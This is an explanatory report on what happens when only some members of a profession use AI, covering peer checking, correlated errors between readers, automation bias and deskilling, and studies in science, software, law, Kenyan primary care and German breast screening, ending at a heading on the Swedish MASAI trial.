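# When only some members of a profession use AI: effects on peer review, credentials and error detection

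## How professionals check one another's work

In peer checking, one member of a profession examines another's work before anyone relies on it. A radiologist reads a scan that a colleague has already read, a lawyer goes through opposing counsel's brief, a referee reads a researcher's manuscript, and a programmer reads a colleague's code before it goes into the product. Professions organise this very differently, but the checker has traditionally worked in much the same way as the person who did the work.

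An AI-augmented practitioner is a qualified professional who uses an artificial intelligence (AI) system for the task in question. An unaided practitioner does the same task without AI, by choice, by rule or for lack of access. In a profession that contains both, the author of a piece of work, its checker, both or neither may use AI. A checking procedure designed for cases where neither uses AI may not work in the other three.

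### Four ordinary checks

Breast screening has the most formal version of this checking. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) describe double reading, in which two trained readers examine each mammogram (breast X-ray), generally independently. If they disagree, a third reader decides or the two discuss the case until they agree. In July 2026 the Commission still preferred this to a single reading, and suggested that each reader read 3,500 to 11,000 mammograms a year. In the United States, however, one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

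Courts rely on opposing lawyers to check each other's work. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for a unanimous court that the American system assumes parties have "competent counsel" who present the facts and arguments for their own side, while judges remain "essentially passive instruments of government". The justices threw out an appeals ruling because the judges below had based it on an argument the defendant had never raised, and they did much the same in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025). Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, a lawyer must not knowingly misstate the law and must disclose a directly adverse authority that the other side has overlooked. The official comment otherwise leaves the opposing party to present the conflicting position. Because the rule covers only what the lawyer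 knows, finding honest mistakes is mainly left to the opponent, and the system does not depend on judges to find them, though they may.

Journals rely on invited referees to assess manuscripts. In *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a charity that advises journals, asks referees to accept a manuscript only if they have the expertise to assess it, can be unbiased and can deliver the report on time. They should admit gaps in their expertise, name any part of the manuscript they have not assessed, and write the report themselves unless the journal lets them involve someone else. Editors have to take much of this on trust because they see the report but not how the referee read the manuscript.

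In software the check is called code review. At Google, an engineer who wants to change the shared code sends the change to a colleague, who comments on it and marks it "looks good to me" once satisfied. One colleague's approval is enough for correctness. The change also needs approval from whoever owns that part of the code and from someone the company has certified in the programming language, though one person often fills all the roles. Google expects a first response within 24 working hours, and it keeps most changes to about 200 lines so that reviewers can meet that deadline. Its engineers also found that reviewers after the first add less than one might expect.

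All four checks depend on the checker being about as able as the author. Journals and hospitals try to secure this directly, Google mostly through the author's choice of a knowledgeable reviewer, and courts through the licence to practise. The checks also depend on the checker having enough time, which is why a 200-line limit is a safety measure as well as a convenience. Finally, they depend on the checker erring independently, so that the checker is no more likely to miss an error because the author missed it. Opposing counsel's motive to disagree helps with this, but a friendly colleague on the same team has no such motive.

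A credential (a licence, certificate, degree or exam result) is also a check, made once and in advance. It lets people who later use the holder's work skip asking whether the holder is competent. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Professional Input* that certification rests on explicit knowledge, the facts and procedures that fit in a textbook, whereas much of what distinguishes an expert comes from experience and is hard to write down. A credential has therefore always been partial evidence. People who rely on one also assume that the holder can still do what the exam tested and now works in roughly the way the exam tested, and AI makes both assumptions less safe.

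### Three gaps

People who worry about a divide between professionals with and without AI may have any of three divides in mind.

Some professionals don't use AI because they lack access to it. A hospital may not have bought the tool, a journal may forbid its referees to use one, or a lawyer's client may not allow documents to leave the office. Funding or a rule change can quickly give them access.

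Professionals who use AI also differ in how skillfully they use it. Two lawyers may have the same subscription, but one knows which questions the system tends to get wrong and looks up every case it cites, while the other pastes the answer into the brief. A survey that asks "do you use AI?" would count them the same way. The difference matters when their work is checked, because the careful lawyer removes errors that the careless one passes on.

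The remaining gap, in the ability to work without the tool, can go unnoticed for as long as the tool is running. In *Is AI Creating Incompetent Experts?*, Kiron Ravindran, a university teacher, describes adding oral examinations to take-home assignments. The submissions read like graduate work, but many of the students then struggled with basic questions about their own method. This is one teacher's impression of students, in an opinion essay, and it includes no measurements of working professionals. But it does show why finished work is poor evidence of what its author can do alone.

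Professionals with better access to AI don't necessarily have better unaided ability. An older radiologist in a clinic without AI may well be better at working unaided than a newly qualified colleague with excellent tools. Researchers who compare users with non-users mostly measure some blend of access and skill, so the size of the difference doesn't help much in identifying who could still find an error if the system were down or wrong.

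### More work, fewer errors each, more errors in total

Two small models help to show what uneven use can do to a check. All the numbers in them are invented for illustration.

The volume model concerns an author and a checker:

errors that pass = pieces of work × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose that authors produce 100 pieces of work, 10% of them contain an error, and the checker catches 60% of the errors. Then 100 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 4 errors go undetected. Now suppose the authors adopt AI. They produce 200 pieces and make errors in only 5% of them, but the checker, who has no AI and no extra hours, catches only 40% of the errors. Then 200 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 6 errors go undetected. The share of pieces with an undetected error has fallen from 4% to 3%, but the total number of undetected errors has risen by 50%.

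The increase in missed errors comes directly from the checking, since the authors make ten errors in either case. To keep the number missed at four, the checker would have to read twice as much with no loss of attention. The work also becomes duller. In the old arrangement the checker finds six errors in 100 pieces, or about one in every 17. In the new one the checker finds four in 200, or one in 50, which probably makes it harder to concentrate.

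Whether the 3% rate or the count of 6 matters more depends on the profession. In screening, the rate matters most, because faster reading by radiologists doesn't double the number of women who come. The count matters more for journal submissions, court filings and code, because their volume can multiply and later work may build on an undetected error. If the checker also has AI, the detection rate could stay the same or rise and the problem might disappear, but that brings in a different difficulty.

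### Two readers who miss the same things

Correlated errors are mistakes that two checkers tend to make on the same items, so that adding the second checker helps less than it seems to. The pair model puts a number on this. Let each of two readers miss a share *m* of the items that contain something to find, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. Then

chance that both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)

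The term m² is the chance that both readers miss an error if their misses are independent. The other term raises that chance to account for readers missing the same errors. It is zero when r = 0. When r = 1, the whole expression equals m, so the second reader catches nothing that the first one missed.

| Pair (invented figures) | Miss rates | Correlation r | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unaided readers | 20% and 20% | 0 | 4% |
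| Two readers with the same AI tool | 10% and 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| One unaided, one with AI | 20% and 10% | 0 | 2% |

A reader with AI misses 10% of items and a reader without it misses 20%, yet two readers with the same AI tool both miss 5.5% of items, compared with 4% for two unaided readers. When a reader with AI misses an item, an unaided partner also misses it 20% of the time. A partner with the same tool misses it 55% of the time (5.5% divided by 10%), because the tool fails to mark the same items for both readers. The best partner for a reader with AI is therefore the person who misses least of what that reader misses, who may not be the person with the best individual score. On these figures, an unaided partner could miss up to 55% of all items and still be a better choice than a partner with the same tool.

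While a profession is adopting AI, a new user's own performance can improve even as joint review gets worse. Suppose two unaided readers jointly miss 4%. One adopts the tool, and the joint miss rate falls to 2%. The other sees the good results and adopts it too, which halves that reader's own miss rate but raises the joint rate to 5.5%. Someone who looked only at individual performance would not notice the increase.

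Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a related result about hiring. Two firms choose in random order from the same candidates, and each ranks them either by its own judgement or with a shared algorithm. Under fairly mild conditions on how the rankings err, there is always an algorithm, more accurate than the humans, that each firm does best to use whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used their own judgement. When both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the runner-up from the same list, with the same errors, instead of a fresh opinion on the remaining candidates. The theorem does not apply directly to error-checking, because hiring is a selection problem, but a fresh opinion has the same value in both.

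Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics make too much of shared algorithms (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They accept that a variety of algorithms brings in more information than a single shared one, provided that the shared one is no better than each of those it replaces. If it is much better, the shared algorithm can have the advantage. Everyone could also use a single ensemble of the various algorithms, which would do at least as well as the variety did, though Hedden and Raghavan are unsure whether this is feasible in practice. The pair model partly supports their point about quality. With r still at 0.5, two readers with AI do better than two unaided readers once each aided reader misses fewer than about 7.4% of items. They do not do better than the mixed pair at any level of accuracy, as long as the unaided partner misses 20% and errs independently.

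The result depends heavily on that last condition. Some tumours are faint and some proofs are confusing for everybody, so two readers can miss the same ones. When the European Commission pooled three studies of film mammography, single reading found 75% of cancers and double reading found 83%. If two readers each missed a quarter of cancers independently, both would miss about 6%, but double reading missed 17%. Arbitration may explain part of the gap, because it can overrule the reader who was right, and the estimates are imprecise. Even so, assuming zero correlation seems to overstate how well human pairs perform. If the misses of the two unaided readers in the table correlated at just 0.1, they would jointly miss 5.6% and lose their lead over the pair with AI. The mixed pair would keep its lead until the correlation between its own readers' misses reached about 0.3.

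Two readers who both use AI may use different tools. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks admit several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, which would favour giving the two readers different tools. It also cites work on systems that look distinct but share pre-trained components and fail the same people, so tools sold under different brands may still make the same errors. The model based on m and r also leaves out false alarms, which a pair of readers can increase even as it catches more errors. The real values of m and r have to be measured, and breast screening in Germany and Sweden has supplied some of the data.

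### Automation bias and deskilling

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It is one way r rises, because if both readers defer to the tool, they both miss what it misses.

Professionals also defer to one another in this way when no AI is involved. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women screened in England, where some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screen, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When both readers agree on a recall, the case can skip arbitration, the step meant to catch hasty recalls. When the first reader saw nothing to worry about, though, second readers recalled 2.3% of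 women whether or not they could see the first decision. The study was observational, and the screening centres that hid the first decision may have differed from the others in other ways.

Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with a machine. According to Ganuthula and Balaraman, people gradually lose the ability because they stop practicing the part of the job that the system has taken over. Ravindran's students are a different case because they may never have had the skill, but a colleague who needs a second opinion would find it hard to tell a lost skill from one that was never learned.

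In the pair model, deskilling raises the miss rate of people who normally work with AI when they read without it. This matters for the mixed pair because a hospital might create one by switching the tool off for one of its two readers. If that reader now misses 40% of items, where a practised unaided reader would miss 20%, the mixed pair jointly misses 4%, the same as two practised unaided readers.

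## Measured differences between practitioners with and without AI

The first large field studies of generative AI (systems that write text or code on request) found that it narrowed the performance gap between workers. In 2023 Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,179 customer support agents, some of whom worked with an AI assistant. According to *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of the early literature, newer and less-skilled agents became substantially better at resolving customers' problems, while the most skilled and experienced gained little. The text of the conversations shows that weaker agents began to write more like strong ones when they had the assistant's recommendations, which may explain their improvement.

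Researchers at Harvard and elsewhere saw a similar pattern that year among consultants at Boston Consulting Group, where the weaker consultants improved most on tasks that suited the AI. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) cites another result from the same experiment as evidence that relying on AI can make some work slower and worse. For *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and graded the work blind. With GPT-4, students at every level saved about the same amount of time. The quality of their analysis rose only slightly and unevenly, and the weakest students gained most.

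This pattern describes people who all had the tool. If it held everywhere, AI would make ability more even across a profession, and checkers would more often review work by people about as able as themselves. But when only some novices have the tool, one that helps novices most can still widen the gap between them and novices without it. Differences in performance may also narrow partly because the best practitioners do worse. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found signs that AI can disrupt the way the best agents work.

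### Selection and effect

Much of the newer evidence points towards wider gaps, but a good part of it compares people who chose to use AI with people who did not. Such a comparison mixes two things:

observed difference = effect of AI on its users + difference that would have existed anyway

The second term is selection. Suppose scientists who adopt AI write five papers a year with it and would have written four without it, while other scientists write two. A researcher who compares the groups would find that AI users write 2.5 times as many papers, although AI raised their output by only 25%.

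Comparing the same person before and after they adopt AI controls for any advantage they had all along, but not for changes that happen at the same time, such as a grant that pays for both a new research assistant and an AI subscription. Random assignment deals with both problems if people accept the group they are assigned to, but in software some have begun to refuse.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

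The largest reported gap comes from comparing scientists who use AI with other scientists who do not. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, since accepted by *Nature*), Hao, Xu and colleagues used a language model to find AI methods in the titles and abstracts of 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead a research project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not.

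"Using AI" here mostly means using machine learning as a research method. A biologist who trains a neural network to sort images of cells counts as a user, while one who asks a chatbot to tidy a manuscript may not. By this measure, only 0.75% of all the papers used AI, though the share has risen steeply. Working this way also requires data, computing power and someone who can program, all of which well-funded laboratories are more likely to have. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had started from similar early-career positions, and they conclude that AI itself contributes to it. That seems fair, but it doesn't establish how much of the threefold gap AI accounts for.

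They also found that papers using AI cover 4.63% less topical ground than other papers and draw 22% less engagement between scientists. The teams behind AI papers are smaller, averaging 1.99 junior scientists instead of 2.89. Co-authors and researchers who build on a paper can notice its errors, so AI-assisted papers may get less of this informal checking even when they go through the same journals.

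The better evidence on chatbots and similar tools comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before journal review) from three archives, covering January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and trained a detector on the difference in word choice. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract the detector flagged. They compared each adopter's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted, leaving out core AI research because it was growing quickly anyway.

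Output after adoption was 36.2% higher on arXiv, which covers mainly physics, mathematics and computer science. It was 52.9% higher on bioRxiv, for biology, and 59.8% higher on SSRN, for social science and law. These increases are far smaller than Hao and colleagues' threefold gap, but the two studies count different kinds of AI, so the difference between their results doesn't show how large the selection effect is.

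Kusumegi and colleagues say they have not identified a causal effect. Their adoption dates are especially weak because the detector can only register authors when they post something. It is therefore more likely to detect an author's AI use during a productive spell, which can make the measured gap too large. However, authors who heavily edit the AI's text stay in the comparison group, and if AI raises their output too, the measured gap will be too small.

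The increase was larger among scholars who probably speak English as a second language, which narrows an old gap. Scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output by 43.0% to 89.3%, depending on the archive, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for scholars with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names are only a rough guide to a person's first language, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI mainly saves time writing in English, since people who write English slowly have the most time to save.

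In the same study, Kusumegi and colleagues compared the complexity of each manuscript's prose, a clue referees have long used, with whether the manuscript later appeared in a journal or conference. They measured complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among manuscripts without signs of AI, but a worse chance among AI-assisted ones. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine learning conference.

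Fluent, complex writing used to take effort, and authors who made that effort had often researched carefully too. A referee who still treats such writing as a sign of careful research will be too generous to weak AI-assisted papers. In terms of the volume model, the number of pieces goes up and the detection rate may well go down. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely on the author's reputation and institution instead, which would undo some of AI's benefit to scholars outside the English-speaking world.

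### Programmers: senior developers gain, and few will work unaided

Software is the profession where AI use is closest to universal. The blogger Dubach gathered three surveys of developers. The analytics company DX found that 92.6% of 121,000 developers used AI coding tools at least monthly, the toolmaker JetBrains found 93%, and the 2025 DORA report found 90%. These figures don't measure how much of the work AI does.

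Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (self-contained blocks of code) in Python. They ran it on more than 30 million contributions by 160,097 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of the Python functions from American developers. The researchers also followed individual developers over time and found that going from no AI-written functions to 29% was associated with a 3.6% rise in the number of commits (saved changes to the code).

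Senior developers accounted for all of that rise. Among them, the same level of use was associated with 6.2% more commits. Early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain, although they used AI in 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced developers. A 2025 preprint of the same study had reported newcomers' heavier use and argued that it would, other things equal, narrow the productivity gap between junior and senior workers. When the researchers later estimated the gains for each group separately, the data suggested that the gap would widen.

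Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to interpret AI-written code and spot its mistakes. If so, using AI well takes much the same ability as reviewing code well, and AI would add most to the output of the people a team also needs as reviewers. This explanation is plausible, but their data don't test it. Commits measure the amount of code, not its quality, and juniors may have had a gain too small to be statistically significant. The data also end in 2024, before developers commonly handed whole tasks to AI agents.

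METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, ran an experiment in the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers chose real tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys that ask professionals how much AI helps them.

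A second experiment, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The returning developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new recruits 4% faster, but both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR does not trust either figure. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld some tasks for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people pickier.

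According to METR, the developers and tasks missing from its experiment seem to be a minority, though they probably include the most active AI users. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* presented this as a general refusal. The experiment probably made AI look worse than it is, because the people and tasks with most to gain from it were missing. Selection usually has the opposite effect, since able early adopters can make AI look better than it is in a simple comparison of users and non-users.

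The comparison group of developers who don't use AI is shrinking as the tools improve. When more than nine developers in ten use AI at least monthly, those who don't are unusual, perhaps because of their employer's rules, the kind of code they write or strong personal views, so comparisons with them are a weaker guide each year to how AI affects a typical programmer.

### Random assignment in law and medicine

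The model in Choi and colleagues' trial helped with speed more than quality. Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) later tested newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They gave upper-level law students six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement and an analysis of a complaint. Each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview (an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering) and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources and bases its answers on them. The working paper had 127 participants, according to LawNext (2025), and both tools improved the quality of work on four of the six assignments.

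Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, with significant gains of 50% to 130%. Students were randomly assigned a tool for each task, so differences in ability can't explain gains of this size. However, the participants were students with no client or opponent to answer to. The averages also don't show whether strong or weak students gained more, so they can't confirm or refute the narrowing that Choi and colleagues saw.

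The graders found work done with Vincent AI clearer, better organised and more professional, but the tool's effect on accuracy was mixed, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. This matters for checking because, as with scientific manuscripts, presentation can improve without a matching improvement in substance. An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* adds that o1-preview deepened the students' analysis but introduced some invented material, while students with Vincent AI produced about as much invented material as students without any AI. Two lawyers who both use AI may therefore send an opponent work with quite different errors.

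The closest real-world example of a profession split evenly between members with and without AI comes from a trial at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship but are not doctors. In early 2025, Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red signal before continuing, but they can ignore the advice.

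*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 57 clinicians who had an AI tool with 49 who did not, over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 randomly sampled visits. The clinicians with AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

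At first, access to the tool alone made little difference. The tool also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its signals, so Penda could count how many of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert. Early on, the figure was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then coached clinicians one to one and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and the figure in the group with AI fell to 20%. The gap in how well clinicians with the same access used the tool also grew. By the end, the best tenth left almost no alerts unresolved, while the worst tenth had slipped back, which Korom and colleagues suspect was because they had stopped engaging with the tool.

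Among clinicians with AI, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. They seem to have learned from the corrections, but the tool was still running, so the drop doesn't show what they could do without it. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a trial with about 100 students in which early use of AI did not reduce their later understanding of the legal principles.

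AI Consult was an informative but far from complete check on the clinicians' work. The physicians who rated the visits found treatment errors in 68.1% of those that ended with a red signal for treatment and in 33.6% of those that ended with a green one. A colleague who skipped the green visits would have missed many errors, at least by the raters' standards. However, two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

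Another difficulty is that the raters judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. The largest improvement, a 32% fall in errors, was in history-taking and examination, where a fuller record would affect the score most. Finding out whether patients did better would require following them.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, which began four days after the first study ended. It involved 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and 9,691 patients. The notes were again better with AI, and reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate was of fewer failures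 with AI, with a range from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. The estimate probably changed direction because the two groups drew their patients from the clinics in very different proportions. The trial did not show that AI reduced treatment failures, though it can't rule out a useful benefit. Prescribing of antibiotics and antimalarials was no better with AI either.

Part of the reason may be how clinicians responded to the warnings. Experts reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in 28.4%. This is the opposite of automation bias. However, one Penda clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool's help she would have missed a child's condition and sent the child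 home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

### A system working alone against doctors working alone

The widest gap in medicine comes from a study that compared doctors with an AI system, rather than with doctors using AI. In October 2026 Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Park (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the system was right on 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors with textbooks and internet search were right on 36%, and doctors without them on 22%. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

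The doctors were generalists, and hospitals normally pass cases this hard to specialists or teams. More importantly for comparing doctors with and without AI, the 83% is the system's result on its own. A doctor working with it might do better by catching some of its mistakes, or worse by rejecting correct advice, as the Penda clinicians often did. Microsoft has started a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should be closer to ordinary practice.

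If every generalist accepted the system's answer, the skill gap between them would disappear on these cases, but they would all be wrong on the same 17%. This is the *r* = 1 case in the pair model.

### Set tasks and open-ended work

AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger practitioners mainly on tasks where someone else sets the problem and the result is fairly short, such as a reply to a customer, a legal analysis for a grader, or a scientific abstract in English. On these tasks a language model can supply a decent standard answer, which helps people a lot if their own answer would have been worse and little if they already work at that level. As models improve, the standard answer may become better than what even strong practitioners produce. Everyone would then gain, and the weakest would still gain most.

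The signs of widening gaps between practitioners come from open-ended work over months or years, where people choose what to work on, decide what to hand to the AI and have to notice when it makes mistakes. Senior programmers increased their output and juniors didn't. At Penda each task was short, but clinicians repeatedly had to decide whether a warning deserved attention, and the gap grew between those who handled warnings well and those who didn't.

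Studies of different kinds of task also use different methods, though. Experimenters usually set the tasks and grade the quality of the work, whereas researchers who observe people at work mostly count what they produce. Some of the contrast may therefore come from measuring quality in one case and quantity in the other. It would help to give junior and senior programmers the same long project, with and without AI, and grade their code, but METR's experience suggests that such a trial would have to pay the unaided group well.

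Some gaps within a profession can also narrow while others widen. Among the scientists whom Kusumegi and colleagues followed, those who probably found English hardest gained most from AI, so adopters became more alike in how much they could write. Over the same period, adopters as a group moved further ahead of non-adopters.

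## Breast screening in Germany and Sweden: pairs of readers with and without AI

Germany offers regular mammograms to women aged 50 to 69, and two radiologists read each one. From July 2021 to February 2023, radiologists at twelve German screening sites could choose, for each examination, whether to read it with AI. For some examinations both readers used AI, and for others only one or neither did. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 461,818 women in this study, called PRAIM. Over much the same period, a Swedish trial called MASAI tested a more drastic arrangement, in which AI determined which examinations got a second human reader.

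### From two readings to one decision

A German screening examination consists of four X-ray images, two of each breast. Two readers examine them independently. If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman gets a normal result. If either does, the examination goes to a consensus conference, where both readers and a head radiologist, sometimes with other colleagues, review the images together. If the finding still worries them, they recall the woman for further tests such as an ultrasound. Otherwise she gets a normal result.

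Of every 1,000 examinations in PRAIM, about 118 went to a conference. The conferences recalled 42 of the women examined, doctors recommended a biopsy for 10, and 6 had breast cancer. Conferences therefore mostly dismiss false alarms. They also review cases where both readers suspect cancer.

A cancer can slip through at either stage:

cancers missed = cancers neither reader marks + cancers a reader marks but the conference dismisses

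The formula for two readers covers only the first of these. The second happens even without AI, as a review of interval cancers in the Swiss "donna" programme shows. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds, in women whose last screening found no cancer. According to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, radiologists had discussed 26.1% of these women at a conference after the previous screening, compared with about 10% of all cases normally. They had sent roughly half of the women they discussed for more tests, which found no cancer, and cleared the others without further tests.

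### Reading with AI by choice

The software in PRAIM, made by the Berlin company Vara, tagged just over half of all examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. If the radiologist marked one of the most suspicious 1.5% as unsuspicious, an alert pointed to the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor an alert. A radiologist who used the ordinary viewing software did not see the tags or alerts, even if the other reader did.

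| Readers who used AI | Women | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 201,079 | 44% |
| One | 152,970 | 33% |
| Both | 107,769 | 23% |

Eisemann and colleagues combined the last two rows into an AI group, so mixed pairs read 59% of that group's examinations. After statistical adjustment, readers detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% range 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

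PRAIM reports no separate results for mixed pairs and pairs in which both readers used AI. It shows that detection was higher when at least one reader had AI, but not whether a second AI user added anything or whether the mixed pairs did best, as the invented figures in the pair model would suggest. The anonymised data are public, so other researchers may be able to make the comparison, but they would have to account for the fact that radiologists didn't choose at random when to use AI.

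### What happened to the alerts

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations were suspicious enough to trigger an alert. Radiologists saw only 2,233 of these alerts because they had already marked the other examinations themselves. They accepted 1,077 alerts and changed their assessments. Of the women in these cases, 541 were recalled. Of those recalled, 204 (38%) had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

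The 204 cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, most of the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may slightly overstate the effect for the mixed pairs, since the alert appears when one reader finds nothing, and the other reader may have marked the same examination.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, just over half of those they saw. They seem to have taken time over these decisions, since the median reading time for examinations with an alert was 99 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for those tagged normal and 30 seconds for those with no AI result. Nobody yet knows how many of these women had cancer, so it is unclear whether the rejections prevented unnecessary recalls or missed chances to find cancer earlier. Unless the other reader objected, the woman got a normal result, and a cancer that the radiologist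 wrongly dismissed would show up only as an interval cancer or at the next screening. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check for these cancers after two to three years.

In the AI group, radiologists also sent 8,032 examinations to a conference even though the software had tagged them "normal". As a result, 1,905 women were recalled, and 20 of them (about 1%) had cancer.

A comparison with the control group hints at automation bias. Vara's software also classified the control group's examinations, though the radiologists weren't meant to see the results. Among examinations the software classed as normal, radiologists found 23 cancers per 100,000 in the control group and 13 in the AI group. This difference could be explained by a "normal" tag making readers less watchful. However, the AI group recalled slightly more of these women (12 per 1,000, against 11), which is evidence against that explanation.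 The figures are unadjusted and come from only 45 cancers, so they justify little more than further study.

### Who chose AI for which examinations

PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists' choice of software nearly invalidated its comparison. Some used Vara's viewer to read all the examinations tagged normal, because they could go through them quickly one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. Vara's viewer lacked a synchronised zoom for part of the study, and conferences went more smoothly when everyone had made their notes in the same program. As a result, the harder examinations tended to end up in the control group.

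This also makes the difference between the two readers in a mixed pair less clear. A radiologist who had finished the normal pile and changed software knew that none of the remaining examinations had been tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues count that radiologist as unaided, although the AI had already done some of the sorting.

To correct for the switching, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, given which radiologists read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then weighted each examination by its estimated chance of being in the other group. An examination with a 90% chance of an AI reading counts as 0.1 if someone used AI and as 0.9 if nobody did. This technique, called overlap weighting, makes the comparison depend mostly on radiologists who regularly worked both ways.

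Before the correction, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 and the control group 6.0, and the AI group had 16% more recalls instead of 2.5% fewer. The claim that AI found more cancer without more recalls depends on the correction. It makes sense that the correction increased the gain in detection, since the control group had the more suspicious examinations. The recall figure presumably changed because the pairs who used AI most also recalled women more readily.

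Several other adjustment methods gave similar results. When Eisemann and colleagues reran the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference nearly vanished, as it should, but its range ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. That is wide enough to include a bias more than half as large as the reported gain. Inside Precision Medicine notes that Stefan Bunk, the second author, is Vara's chief technology officer. According to Vara's *PRAIM*, 40% of Germany's screening centres use its software, so the company has a large stake in the result.

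The researchers also simulated a programme in which no human reads the examinations tagged normal. In the simulation, detection stayed 16.7% above the control group's and recalls fell 15%. Alexander Katalinic, the senior author, told Inside Precision Medicine that AI should be able to replace at least one of the two readers, though perhaps only for examinations tagged normal. Radiologists in Sweden were already trying a similar approach on real patients.

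### MASAI: one reader for most women

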